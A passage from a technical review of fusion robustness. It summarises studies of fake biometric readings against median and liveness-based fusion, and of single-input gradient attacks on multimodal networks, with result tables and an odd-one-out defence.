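The median's error rate rises by less than half a percentage point when the impostor adds a second fake, and by 2.7 points with a third. The median's guarantee no longer holds with three fakes, because they are a majority of the five readings. Without any fakes, however, the median has an error rate of 0.42%, while the sum makes no errors in this small test.

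Wild and colleagues designed the median filter to avoid that drawback. It discards every score more than a set distance from the median and averages the rest. The result is the ordinary mean if the distance is very large and the median if it is very small. The narrow version in the table sets the distance to half the standard deviation of the five scores. It made no errors without fakes, and its error with one fake was less than half the sum's.

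The method in the last row also uses a liveness score, which is a detector's estimate of how likely a reading is to come from a live person. Each reading becomes a point with a match score and a liveness score. The filter keeps the points near their geometric median, averages them and passes the average to a trained classifier.

Wild and colleagues compare an error range of 0.47% to 1.81% for the median with liveness scores against 0% to 12.24% for the sum without them. Most of that advantage must come from the liveness scores, because the error is still only 1.81% when all five readings are fakes and the median has no genuine reading to select. The rows without fake detection are therefore the fair test of the rules.

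Detecting fakes was not enough on its own either. When Wild and colleagues rejected any attempt in which one of the five readings looked fake, the equal error rate was about 22%, because false alarms from the five checks add up.

The figures are much lower than those of Biggio and colleagues, but the two sets are not comparable. The equal error rate is calculated with a new threshold for each number of fakes, which an operator unaware of an attack could not choose. Also, when only one finger was fake, three real ones still counted against it. The sum's error was 1.19% when the one fake was always a finger and 7.33% when it was always the face. Wild and colleagues note that their face images were of difficult quality, which may have contributed to the gap.

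### Networks attacked through one of three inputs

Biometric fakes are crude compared with gradient-based attacks. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022), Yang, Lin and colleagues, a different group from the *Among Us* team, used such attacks on networks with three kinds of input. They altered one input with ten steps of projected gradient descent and left the other two unchanged.

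One of their systems is the kind of ensemble that Fort and Lakshminarayanan warn about. It averages the logits of three separately trained networks, one for the images of a video, one for the motion between frames and one for the sound. Its task was to name the action in clips of people working in kitchens, using one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. The table gives the percentage of clips for which both words were right.

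| System | No attack | Images attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of logits | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Joined features | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Only the two clean inputs | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |
| Odd-one-out defence | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |

Changing any one input, within about the usual limit for images and motion, reduced the accuracy of the averaged logits to zero. The other two networks' logits did not change, so the attacked network caused the whole loss. The two clean inputs still contained useful information, since networks that received only those inputs named 22% to 26% of the actions correctly. This is the most direct evidence that a bounded input attack can make one member's logits large enough to decide an average.

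The attacker did not need to know that the logits were averaged. Yang and colleagues also computed the change against a network that received only one input, without using the other inputs or the fusion step, and the ensemble's accuracy was then between 0.1% and 0.5%. An attack designed only to make one network as wrong as possible apparently inflates that network's logits enough to outweigh those of two others.

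The attacked network may decide the ensemble's output mainly by raising the logits of wrong classes. Under the direct attack, the ensemble ranked the correct verb first for less than 1% of clips, but in the top five for 48% to 64%. If the attacked network had given the correct verb a hugely negative logit, the verb should have dropped further.

Yang and colleagues call this system soft voting, but they did not test averaging probabilities. Doing so might have classified correctly the clips on which the two clean networks gave the correct action an average lead of more than 0.5, though the lead is probably often smaller on a task this hard.

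The inputs were more redundant in a test on finding cars in street scenes, which used a camera image and two depth maps, one from a laser scanner and one from a pair of cameras. Each input alone gave an average precision (a measure that rewards finding cars and penalises false alarms) of at least 87 out of 100. Combining the three networks by averaging gave 93.6. Attacking only the camera image reduced this to 12.6, and attacking only one of the depth maps reduced it to about 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that on both tasks, the fused models did not do significantly better than a single-input model under the same attack.

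Sorting film reviews into positive and negative was a partial exception. Averaging classified 78.1% of the reviews correctly without an attack and 52.6%, about chance, when the attacker altered the sound. Replacing one word per sentence in the transcript lowered accuracy to 35.5%. The text was also the most informative of the three inputs, so the attack on the most useful source again did the most harm.

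In a smaller experiment in the same study, one network processed several video frames separately, and the system averaged its outputs. The attacker altered one frame. The outcome was very different from that of the larger experiment.

| Frames averaged | No attack | One frame attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 73.0% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 73.5% | 67.0% |

With three frames, the average kept 85% of its accuracy, whereas in the kitchen test one attacked input out of three removed all of it. Both tests used three inputs, so the number of members cannot explain the difference. The clean frames probably agreed by large margins, because frames from one video look alike and a single network gives them logits on the same scale. In the kitchen test, even the unattacked ensemble was wrong about most clips, which suggests small margins. The attack on the frames may also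 have been weaker, since Yang and colleagues do not report its strength.

Their defence tries to find the altered input and ignore it. A small network compares the features extracted from the three inputs and estimates the probability that each input is inconsistent with the others, or that none is. Four fusion networks then combine the features. Three each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses all three. The estimated probabilities determine how much each fusion network contributes. Training uses attacks on the complete system but leaves the large networks that process the inputs unchanged.

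On the kitchen clips, the defence came within about 5 points of a system that was told which input to ignore. For the cars, it kept an average precision of 85 to 90. It identified the altered input 94% to 98% of the time in the street scenes and 73% to 89% of the time in the kitchen, where the inputs have less in common. When Yang and colleagues replaced this step with a random choice, kitchen accuracy under attack was again zero.

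The attacker in these tests knew the defence and could compute gradients through it, but took only ten steps. The defence had trained on the same kind of attack, and it assumes that at most one input is false. The attacks also changed stored data. A real attacker would have to produce the same change through a microphone, camera or laser scanner, which Yang and colleagues leave to later work.
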